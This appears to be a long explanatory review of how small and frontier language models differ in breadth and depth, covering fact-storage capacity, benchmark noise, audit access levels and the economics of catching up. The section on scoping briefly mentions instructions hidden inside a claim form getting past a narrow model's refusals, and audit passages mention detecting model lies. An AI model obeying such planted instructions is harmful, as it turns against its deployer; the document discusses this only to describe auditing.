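# Capability Breadth and Depth in Small and Frontier Language Models, and the Case for Narrow Auditable Models

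## What breadth, depth and a narrow model are

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. People use it to answer questions, write programs or sort documents. These models vary in size by a factor of a thousand or more. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, count a model as small if it runs on a consumer device with low delay for one user. In 2026 that means roughly under 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They use "frontier model" for one of the most capable language models available at the time. A small model is cheap to run and can work on private documents without sending them to an outside server. The capability its owner gives up in exchange depends a good deal on the task.

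VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, is one example. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that the model scored 94.3 on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 91.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google flagship of undisclosed size. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9. Other small models also beat frontier models on some tasks and trail far behind on others. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) found in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* that a half-billion-parameter model tuned to label the relations between names in a text beats GPT-5.4 at that task. On a collection of command-line tasks, however, the best small models finish 28.8% and the best frontier systems 87.4%.

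A small model may mainly lack breadth, handling fewer kinds of task than a frontier model but doing those about as well. Or it may be worse at nearly every task, with a gap that doesn't show when the task is easy enough. Which of these is true matters for the proposal to confine a model to one narrow task, in the hope that people can then evaluate and audit it more thoroughly than they can a general model.

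### Training

Billions of parameters (or weights) together fix how a network turns input text into output text, and training is the process of setting them. Pre-training comes first and usually costs the most. An algorithm runs through an enormous quantity of text, has the network predict each next word or piece of a word (a token), and nudges the parameters so that the true one becomes more likely. Developers of small models push this stage very far. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment*, reviewed 68 models and found that recent ones typically train on more than 1.5 trillion tokens. A well-known rule of thumb would suggest 20 tokens per parameter, or 60 billion for a 3-billion-parameter model. (Their "small" runs from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, so findings about small models do not always concern the same models.)

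Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as insurance claims with their correct categories. It need not change every parameter. A low-rank adapter freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin grids, *d* × *r* and *r* × *d*, to a *d* × *d* grid of those weights. Training then sets 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 2,048 and *r* = 32, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 4.2 million, or about 3%. Christou and Tsoumakas trained adapters 2.4% to 3.9% the size of the underlying model on a single consumer graphics card.

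Distillation and pruning both produce a smaller model from a large one. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", often by matching the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. Pruning deletes parts of the large network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe one way to choose those parts by switching off each group of parameters in turn, measuring how much the error on the wanted task changes, and deleting the groups whose removal changes it least. Some retraining usually follows.

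VibeThinker-3B's developers used a mixture of these methods. They fine-tuned an existing 3-billion-parameter coding model on worked solutions from stronger models. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that pass an automatic check.

### Testing and auditing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A zero-shot prompt gives the model an instruction and the case to be answered, while a few-shot prompt also includes a handful of solved examples before the case. The choice of prompt can bias a comparison between models. Lu and colleagues found that five examples raised small models' accuracy by 2.1% on average, with larger models generally gaining more. Comparing a fine-tuned model with a zero-shot one introduces a much larger bias, since only the fine-tuned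 model has been trained on the task.

Benchmark scores are also noisy, as the AIME result above shows. The competition has thirty questions, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation methods, reports that two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by fifteen points. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, which removes most of the seed noise from their model's score, but its 2.6-point lead is still smaller than the value of one question. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the rival figures also come from published reports and leaderboards, with no shared test setup. It seems fairer to describe the model as level with Gemini 3 Pro on AIME than as ahead of it.

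A benchmark measures abilities that somebody thought to test. An audit is a structured search for behaviour that a model has beyond what its developer states, and auditors differ in how much of the model they can reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs.
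- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each token or some of the network's intermediate values (its activations).
- White-box access opens the whole system, including the right to fine-tune it.

Most outside evaluations today are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The main worry is a false negative, where the model has a dangerous ability but no prompt brings it out.

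How much access helps an audit depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the audited model, their number of queries and their size. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, most of the benefit came from the first step into the hidden layers, and going deeper added little.

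### Breadth and depth

The two words come from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper on levels of general AI. Depth is how well a system performs on a given task. Breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. Write *s*(*m*, *t*) for the score of model *m* on task *t*, from 0 to 100. Depth on task *t* is then *s*(*m*, *t*) itself, and breadth at a threshold τ is a share of the task list:

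B(*m*, τ) = (number of tasks with *s*(*m*, *t*) ≥ τ) ÷ (number of tasks)

The score should cover the hardest cases of the task and reliability across repeated attempts, and a single number may not show either. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in *k* tries as pass@k. A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a problem has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@10 of 97%.

The threshold does more work than one might expect. The scores below are invented.

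| Task | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets | 96 | 94 |
| Summarising a news article | 84 | 93 |
| Answering contract-law questions | 72 | 91 |
| Fixing a bug in a large program | 63 | 88 |
| Planning a long data analysis | 61 | 74 |
| **Tasks at 60 or above** | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| **Tasks at 85 or above** | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Tasks at 95 or above** | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

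With the same scores, which model is broader depends on the threshold. At 60, the models are equally broad. At 85, the frontier model covers four times as many tasks, and at 95 the small model is broader because of its ticket-sorting score.

Real scores show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues list scores for both VibeThinker-3B and Gemini 3 Pro on nine benchmarks. At a threshold of 70, each model passes eight of the nine. At 80, VibeThinker-3B passes five and Gemini 3 Pro passes seven. At 95, VibeThinker-3B passes none and Gemini 3 Pro passes three. The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the threshold. Seven of the nine test competition mathematics or programming, which VibeThinker-3B's developers trained it for, and only GPQA-Diamond depends heavily on knowledge. Including more knowledge-heavy benchmarks would probably have widened the gap at most thresholds.

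Breadth and depth both summarize the same table of scores. Averaging the breadth gap over every threshold from 0 to 100 gives exactly the difference in mean score, which is 12.8 points in the invented table. The spread of the shortfall across tasks can distinguish a lack of breadth from a lack of depth. If small models lacked only breadth, the differences would be near zero on many tasks and very large on the rest. A general lack of depth would look more like a deficit that appears on nearly every task and grows as tasks get harder. The invented small model is 2 points ahead on the first task and 9, 19, 25 and 13 points behind on the next four, which fits neither pattern cleanly.

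Researchers have tried to measure breadth and depth less arbitrarily. Morris and colleagues base their thresholds on human performance, so a "Competent" general system must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The required score can then differ from task to task, as it should, because an error rate that is acceptable in sorting tickets could be lethal in prescribing drugs. They sort systems into only two classes of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this binary and propose five levels, the highest being a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) instead orders tasks by the resources needed to solve them, plots success against that difficulty, and measures generality by how tightly performance concentrates along the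 difficulty axis. Relabelling the tasks therefore doesn't change the result. However, the method needs a single difficulty scale that holds for mathematics, law and shell commands, which is hard to find.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People call a model narrow for at least three reasons, and an auditor has to find out which one applies. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a small model that an insurer uses to sort claims could also write convincing phishing emails.

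The model may have few abilities, and be unable to write such an email because it never learned how or because somebody removed the skill. Michaud and colleagues set out to build this kind of model. They suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier to understand mechanically and to verify, but they offer this as a reason for the research and did not test it. To check a claim of inability, an auditor has to try hard to draw the ability out. Refusals to a few hundred prompts are weak evidence. A better test is to fine-tune the model briefly on phishing emails and see how fast the skill appears, which requires white-box access.

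A model can also be narrow by having many abilities but few permitted behaviours. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this scoping, where the model answers requests that serve its purpose and refuses all others. They observe that even a single-purpose deployment needs general language understanding, so the model may well keep its wider abilities. An auditor therefore has to test whether disguised requests, or instructions hidden inside a claim form, can get past the refusals, and ask what happens if someone retrains the model.

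In the remaining sense, only the use is narrow. The insurer gives the model only claim forms, but the model itself could be as general as any chatbot. An auditor would then learn little about whether the arrangement is safe from auditing the model. The auditor should look at who can send it text, what the surrounding software does with the output, and whether another department could use the same weights for another purpose.

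Fine-tuning alone does not produce a model with few abilities. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can remove the adapter and recover the general model.

European law draws a similar distinction between what a model can do and how it is sold. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its competence at a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", as quoted in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough indicator of more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, plus the ability to generate language, images or video. That much computation is typical for a model of about one billion parameters, so even a small model can count as general-purpose. The law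 firm Freshfields notes that models limited to a task such as transcribing speech fall outside the definition even if their training exceeds the computation threshold.

### Three views of the gap

One view is that small models mainly lack breadth. To explain this, Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into a compact core, while open-ended knowledge needs many parameters because it covers so many facts, concepts and rare cases.

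Others hold that small models are weaker at every hard task, and that they match frontier models only when a task is easy enough, or they have had enough training on it, for both to score near the top. They can cite Suvarna and colleagues, who found that small and frontier models fail at command-line tasks in broadly the same ways, but that small models fail more often.

Another view is that we can't say whether two models differ in breadth or depth until we specify the task list, the threshold, the number of attempts and the help each model gets. On this view, changing any of these can make the same two models seem to differ in breadth, in depth or hardly at all.

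## How many facts a model of a given size can store

The view that small models mainly lack breadth rests partly on the claim that facts take up room in a network, so a smaller network can store fewer of them. Researchers can check this with some precision because information theory sets a minimum number of bits needed to store a fact.

Take the founding year of a university, and suppose that any year from 1500 to 2025 is equally likely. Picking out one of roughly 500 years takes about 9 bits, or yes-or-no choices, since 2⁹ = 512. No training method can do better unless the year follows from something else the model holds. So if training packs *c* bits into each parameter, a collection of facts amounting to *F* bits needs at least this many parameters:

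*N* ≥ *F* ÷ *c*

Weights that occupy *B* bits in total have at most 2^*B* possible settings, so they can represent at most 2^*B* different collections of facts. A 16-bit parameter can therefore hold at most 16 bits of information, but researchers have to measure how much it actually holds after training.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used short biographies of invented people to measure how many facts a model can store. Each biography gives a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. It also gives the city of work, but the employer determines that city, so it adds no information. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits.

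Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on up to 10 million biographies, then measured the probability each network gave to the correct values. With 200 possible birth cities, a network that gives someone's true birth city a probability of 1 in 200 has learned nothing about it. A network that gives it a probability of 1 has learned all 7.6 bits, and one that gives it 1 in 2 has learned 6.6 bits. They added up the bits learned, including those for the names, and divided by the number of parameters. The best networks reached 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3, almost regardless of their shape.

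At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model can hold at most 6 billion bits, or about 126 million of these biographies. A trillion-parameter model can hold at most 2 trillion bits, or about 42 billion biographies, roughly five for every person alive. Both counts leave out the bits needed to store the names, so the actual limits are somewhat lower. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters.

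Real models probably fall well short of these limits. Storing 2 bits per parameter took 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and with 100 exposures models stored only 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits, as people often do to fit a model on a phone, cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 3-billion-parameter model would hold only 44 million biographies.

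Irrelevant training text can reduce capacity even more. When seven-eighths of the text was junk and the network saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. At 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. This favors narrow models, since a developer who controls the training text can probably fit far more of one domain's facts into a small network than they could by training it on a general mixture of web pages.

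Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* (This is not the Morris group that defined breadth and depth.) They trained small networks on random token sequences, which contain no patterns, so the networks could only memorize them. They then calculated how many fewer bits are needed to encode the sequences when the decoder can use the network. The number of bits saved rises with the size of the training set until it levels off at the network's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same kind of test on networks that memorized random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

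The constant therefore depends a good deal on the set-up. Over this range, a 3-billion-parameter model could store between 49 million and 227 million biographies. If capacity grows in proportion to size, though, a trillion-parameter model can store 333 times as much as a 3-billion-parameter one, whichever constant is right.

### An apparent exception

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported something that looks incompatible with this. A transformer is the standard type of network behind language models, and its dimension is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. They trained one-layer transformers on random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the smallest dimension *d* at which the network learned all *N* of them. For *N* between 45 and 49,920 the best fit was

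*d* = 2.756 ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09

In experiments over a limited range, the number of facts a transformer could store grew exponentially with its dimension.

It stops looking strange once we count all the parameters. At the largest size, the network had a dimension of 19 and 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds a row of 19 numbers for every entity and relation. The facts come to 49,920 × log₂ 16,640, or about 700,000 bits. If the 4,617 parameters stored all the facts, each would have to hold 152 bits, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can. The table's 16,643 rows add about 316,000 parameters, which brings the average down to 2.18 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits at their six largest sizes, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

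The exponential growth depends on leaving out the embedding table, which grows with the number of entities. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may have much greater capacity than earlier estimates implied, but their results give little support for that when the embedding table is counted. They also did not test whether the exponential relation holds in a working language model, which has a fixed vocabulary and splits rare names into several tokens.

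Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √*N* parameters are enough to memorize *N* facts. By the counting argument, *N* independent yes-or-no facts need *N* bits, so each of those √*N* parameters would have to store about √*N* bits. For a million facts, that is about a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each. Parameters in real models have far fewer bits, so the theorem is compatible with the measurements.

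### What released models can recall

Synthetic biographies show what a network could store, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests what released models know. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, then removed 89 that were ambiguous or faulty. An easy question asks for the capital of Portugal. Harder ones ask when a little-known museum opened, or what a computer scientist with a few dozen citations works on. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers on the remaining questions, with no penalty for wrong answers. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and the figures below come from the revised version.

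Across 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 points to the score. Size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.910). On the fitted line, a trillion-parameter model scores about 40 points above a 3-billion-parameter one. The score grows only with the logarithm of size, even though capacity grows in proportion to size, because a few facts are famous and a great many are obscure. Most of the added capacity stores facts that any one test barely samples.

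The slope of the line partly reflects the design of the test. Li sorted the questions by which of six "landmark" models could answer them. A tier-4 question, for example, is one that a 235-billion-parameter model answers and a 32-billion-parameter model doesn't. Each tier is worth a seventh of the score, or 14.3 points. The five landmarks with public weights run from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters, and the largest gains four tiers over the smallest, so the sorting alone produces a slope of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. The more informative result is that dozens of other models, from 19 developers, fall near the same line, which the sorting doesn't guarantee.

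Li also uses the line to estimate the size of models from their recall when developers keep the size secret. The 90% band is about a factor of three in either direction, so a model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could have anywhere from 300 billion to 3 trillion. The uncertainty may be even greater for the largest models. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, found that the first version's code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's text, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion. It seems best to ignore these size estimates and keep the results that survived the check, including the link between recall and the logarithm of size.

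Another finding that held up concerns mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Their total parameter count predicts recall better (R² = 0.67) than their active parameter count (0.41). Sturb and LawrenceC note that active counts cluster in a narrow range, which exaggerates the difference, and that the typical error in predicting size is only 13% larger with active parameters. But Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in a controlled setting, where a network with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time and its storage capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. For someone fitting a model onto a laptop, this means that storing more facts takes more memory even when it adds little computation.

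### Topic frequency

A study from May 2026 adds how often a topic appears in print. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored every reference for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

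where *P* is the size in billions of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The fit explains 60% of the variance over all 16 models and 74% to 94% within a single developer's family. Differences in training presumably account for much of the rest. *S* is only a proxy for what the models read, since Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data. One of them also co-founded the service that graded the references, though the other four checked its verdicts against human raters and found 94% agreement.

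For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the formula gives 0.16 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for a 405-billion-parameter one. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, it gives 0.02 and 0.35. The gap is smaller on the rare topic because both models do badly there. Li's tiers show a similar pattern, with a tenfold increase in size adding 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the hardest. Someone writing a knowledge test can therefore make small models look nearly equal to frontier models or far behind them by choosing how obscure the questions are.

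Low recall can also show up as repetition. The smallest model in the study, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different publication years.

### Skills fit into fewer parameters over time

Small models improve quickly on most benchmarks without growing, which would not happen if all their abilities behaved like recall of obscure facts. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced capability density, a measure of ability per parameter. It is the estimated size a reference model would need to get the same scores, divided by the model's actual size. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the earlier paper fitted a trend to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model would match a 37-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

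Li looked for the same trend in the recall of obscure facts. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed model size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically different from zero. The Densing Law would have implied about 1.3. Sturb and LawrenceC tested the first version of this result with several other analyses, and it held in all of them. They correctly add that the result doesn't refute the Densing Law in general, which was never meant to cover factual recall.

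Published scores on standard benchmarks fit the same division. Li estimated how far size predicts each score, and how fast the score rises when size stays the same:

| Benchmark | Models | R² with size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.904 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.705 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.689 | 0.82 |
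| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.520 | 1.99 |

Ten models is a small sample, and developers choose which scores to publish. The exact doubling time is also somewhat doubtful. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability and that the calculation relies on widely used benchmarks, whose questions tend to leak into training data. Sturb and LawrenceC object that the reference models were tiny in-house ones, and ask whether the trend reflects developers using ever more computation to train small models. If so, anyone who runs a small model would still benefit, but the trend could not continue at the same pace without further increases in training computation.

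A more controlled experiment supports the distinction between facts and skills. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that pass each input through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Looped models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. On synthetic facts, however, looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter. The looped networks did better on tasks that combine several facts, so in this experiment looping improved how the networks used knowledge without increasing how much they stored. VibeThinker-3B fits the same pattern, since it is strong in mathematics but scores lower on knowledge.

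### From fewer facts to less breadth

Storing fewer facts reduces a small model's breadth only if some tasks need facts that it lacks and can't get another way.

Many narrow tasks need few facts. For example, a pharmacy might have 20,000 products and need 500 bits of information about each, or 10 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them would take 5 million parameters, less than 0.2% of a 3-billion-parameter model. Even at a tenth of that ideal capacity, the facts would take up less than 2% of the model. The developer's difficulty would be including each fact in the training text often enough for the model to learn it.

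Retrieval can supply facts that don't fit in a model. Software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt, so the model only has to read the fact. Smith and colleagues recommend this for very rare topics. On rural school dropout, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.43. They estimate that reaching 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give nearer 33 trillion. Both sizes are impractical, and it would be easier to give the model access to a folder containing the 32 works.

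Retrieval only helps if the model recognizes that it needs to look something up, writes a sensible query and rejects passages that don't answer it. A model with little stored medicine could fail to search for a disease because it has no facts about it. Neither Li nor Smith and colleagues measured how much retrieval narrows the gap between small and large models. Li treats retrieval as a source of error, since a model with a hidden search tool could score well while storing very little. Someone choosing a model for a job would instead want to compare models that all have the same search tool.

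A model's test score can also differ from what it has stored. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li thinks refusals explain most of the drop, although outsiders can't confirm that the newer model still holds the facts. Google's smaller Gemma models usually guess instead of refusing. On the obscure questions of the fifth to seventh tiers, 89% to 97% of their failures are wrong answers and the rest are refusals. Because errors aren't penalized, guessing can only help a score. Comparing a cautious frontier model with a small model that always guesses therefore tends to understate the difference in what they know. It also hides a difference in reliability that would matter a great deal to a user.

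The argument's most serious weakness is its division between facts and skills. Li writes a model's parameters as a sum of three parts, for facts, for procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and for language. Nobody has located these parts in a real model or measured their sizes. Li infers the division from how scores behave, and the looped networks make it more plausible, but the same weights could serve all three purposes. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text memorize particular examples until their capacity fills up, then begin to replace that memorization with general patterns. Facts and skills therefore seem to compete for the same space, and a model with less space could end up worse at both.

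Comparing released models can't easily settle this, because their scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, following a single general factor. It also isn't always clear how much an ability depends on reasoning and how much on stored facts. Someone who is good at repairing servers reasons well about faults, but also remembers hundreds of commands, options and error messages, most of them obscure. If difficult practical work usually requires many such facts, a model with limited storage would do poorly on the hardest cases of a task, and so would lack depth.

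## When a small model can catch up, depending on the measure

Small models keep improving as developers find better training methods and chips get cheaper. Frontier developers benefit from the same progress and also spend more on each new model. Whether a developer on a small budget can ever catch up depends on what we measure.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a small model can eventually catch up on the usual measures. They call a model "meek" if its developer has a fixed budget, such as $1,000 for each new model, while the frontier developer's budget grows exponentially.

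### The gap in loss

Their argument concerns loss, the quantity that pre-training reduces. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the true next token, averaged over a large body of text. It falls as a power of the computation that goes into training:

*L*(*C*) = *A* · *C*^(−α) + *L*₀

Here *C* is effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training multiplied by a factor for how much algorithms have improved. *L*₀ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Gundlach and colleagues use *A* = 1,070, α = 0.155 and *L*₀ = 1.7.

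Suppose both developers start with effective compute *C*₀. Each year, a dollar buys *g*ₕ = 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation worth *g*ₐ = 2.8 times as much. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by *g*ᵢ = 3.57. After *t* years, the gap in loss is

Δ*L* = *A*[(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)^*t* *C*₀]^(−α) − *A*[(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ)^*t* *C*₀]^(−α)

If both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations, the formula gives these values:

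| Years | Frontier budget | Meek loss above the floor | Frontier loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the frontier developer is close to the floor and has little left to gain. The last row is only a mathematical illustration, since nobody will spend $114 trillion on a model. But Gundlach and colleagues found that halting the growth in spending after five years barely changes the gap.

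As hardware gets cheaper, a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 can train a larger model, but a model that has to stay at 3 billion parameters doesn't get that benefit. Li found that recall of obscure facts hasn't improved at a fixed size, which suggests that part of the small model's gap with the best models won't close. Data from 2025 tentatively support this distinction between budget and size. On MMLU-Pro, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly narrowed the gap with the best models overall. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, though they call those data inconclusive.

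A small gap in loss can also hide a large gap in ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on an OpenAI test set, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. (The test set differs from the one behind the formula, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the table.)

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out whatever a model learns after pre-training. What it learns then can help developers who can't afford much pre-training. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that when loss is held fixed, open reasoning models still improve on a combined index of benchmarks about half as fast as the best open models.

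### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which other measures behave like loss. (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are among the colleagues.) Let *P*(*C*) be a model's performance as a function of effective compute, and assume that it changes smoothly and never falls as *C* grows. Two developers start at *C*₀, and their compute grows by factors of *a* and *b* a year, with *b* > *a* > 1. The measure is meek if

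*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for every choice of *a*, *b* and *C*₀. Otherwise it is mighty, and the frontier developer can keep a lasting advantage.

Every bounded measure is meek if it never falls as compute grows. Accuracy, for example, can't exceed 100%, so it must level off, perhaps below 100%. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both approach the same level, and the frontier developer gets there sooner. The breadth share B(*m*, τ) is also bounded. By the same argument, if the list of tasks and the threshold are fixed, the meek developer eventually covers the same share as the frontier developer.

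Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, provided that its growth is regular enough. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are *t* ln *b* + ln *C*₀ and *t* ln *a* + ln *C*₀, and their ratio approaches ln *b* ÷ ln *a*. The difference in log log *C* therefore approaches the logarithm of that ratio, which is 0.66 with Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates (*b* = 14 and *a* = 3.92). Very few useful measures grow more slowly than log log *C*, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ operations.

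A small model can catch up on one measure of an ability but not on another. In chess, a program's win rate against the human world champion can't exceed 100%, and a program running on a cheap phone can already beat the champion. But a program's playing strength may keep rising with more computation, which matters to someone whose program has to beat other programs.

### Accuracy and nines

Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but there is no limit to how many times a developer can cut the error rate tenfold. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy adds 9 points, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, yet each step removes nine-tenths of the errors, which engineers call adding a nine of reliability. Such differences are hard to see near the top of a benchmark's scale, which is one reason Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses an item-response model to estimate a single open-ended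 ability score from many benchmarks.

Fogelson and colleagues use the same scaling law to estimate how much compute it takes to reduce errors. Let *L* now be the loss above the floor, so that a model gives each correct token a probability of about e^(−*L*). If an answer needs *T* correct tokens and errors are independent, accuracy is e^(−*LT*), and the error rate is roughly *LT* when it is small. Halving the error rate therefore requires halving *L*. Since *L* is proportional to *C*^(−α), this takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or about 87 times with α = 0.155.

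Gaining a full nine of accuracy takes 10^(1/α), or 2.8 million, times the compute. At the growth rates above, the frontier developer would gain a nine every 5.6 years and the meek developer every 10.9 years. Their accuracies would converge, but the gap in nines would keep growing forever.

This resource requirement applies to general pre-training. Fine-tuning can cut errors on a chosen task with far fewer resources, which is how Christou and Tsoumakas got a half-billion-parameter model to outperform GPT-5.4 at labeling relations.

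An extra nine is worth most when a task has many steps. Suppose one model makes an error on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of finishing *n* steps is (1 − ε)^*n*, where ε is the error rate:

| Steps | Success with 1% error per step | Success with 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
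| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

On a benchmark of single steps, the two models would score 0.9 percentage points apart. On a 500-step task, one would almost always fail and the other would succeed about 61% of the time.

The longest task that a model completes half the time is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − ε) steps, which is 69 for the weaker model and 693 for the stronger one. This length has no ceiling and grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ ε. The evaluation organization METR uses a similar measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

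### What the independence assumption hides

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, regardless of the task or what happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Tasks can vary widely in difficulty. A model that gets every step wrong in 1% of tasks and every step right in the rest also has an average error of 1% per step, but it completes 99% of 500-step tasks instead of 0.7%. A model that can check and correct its work would also complete more tasks than the formula predicts.

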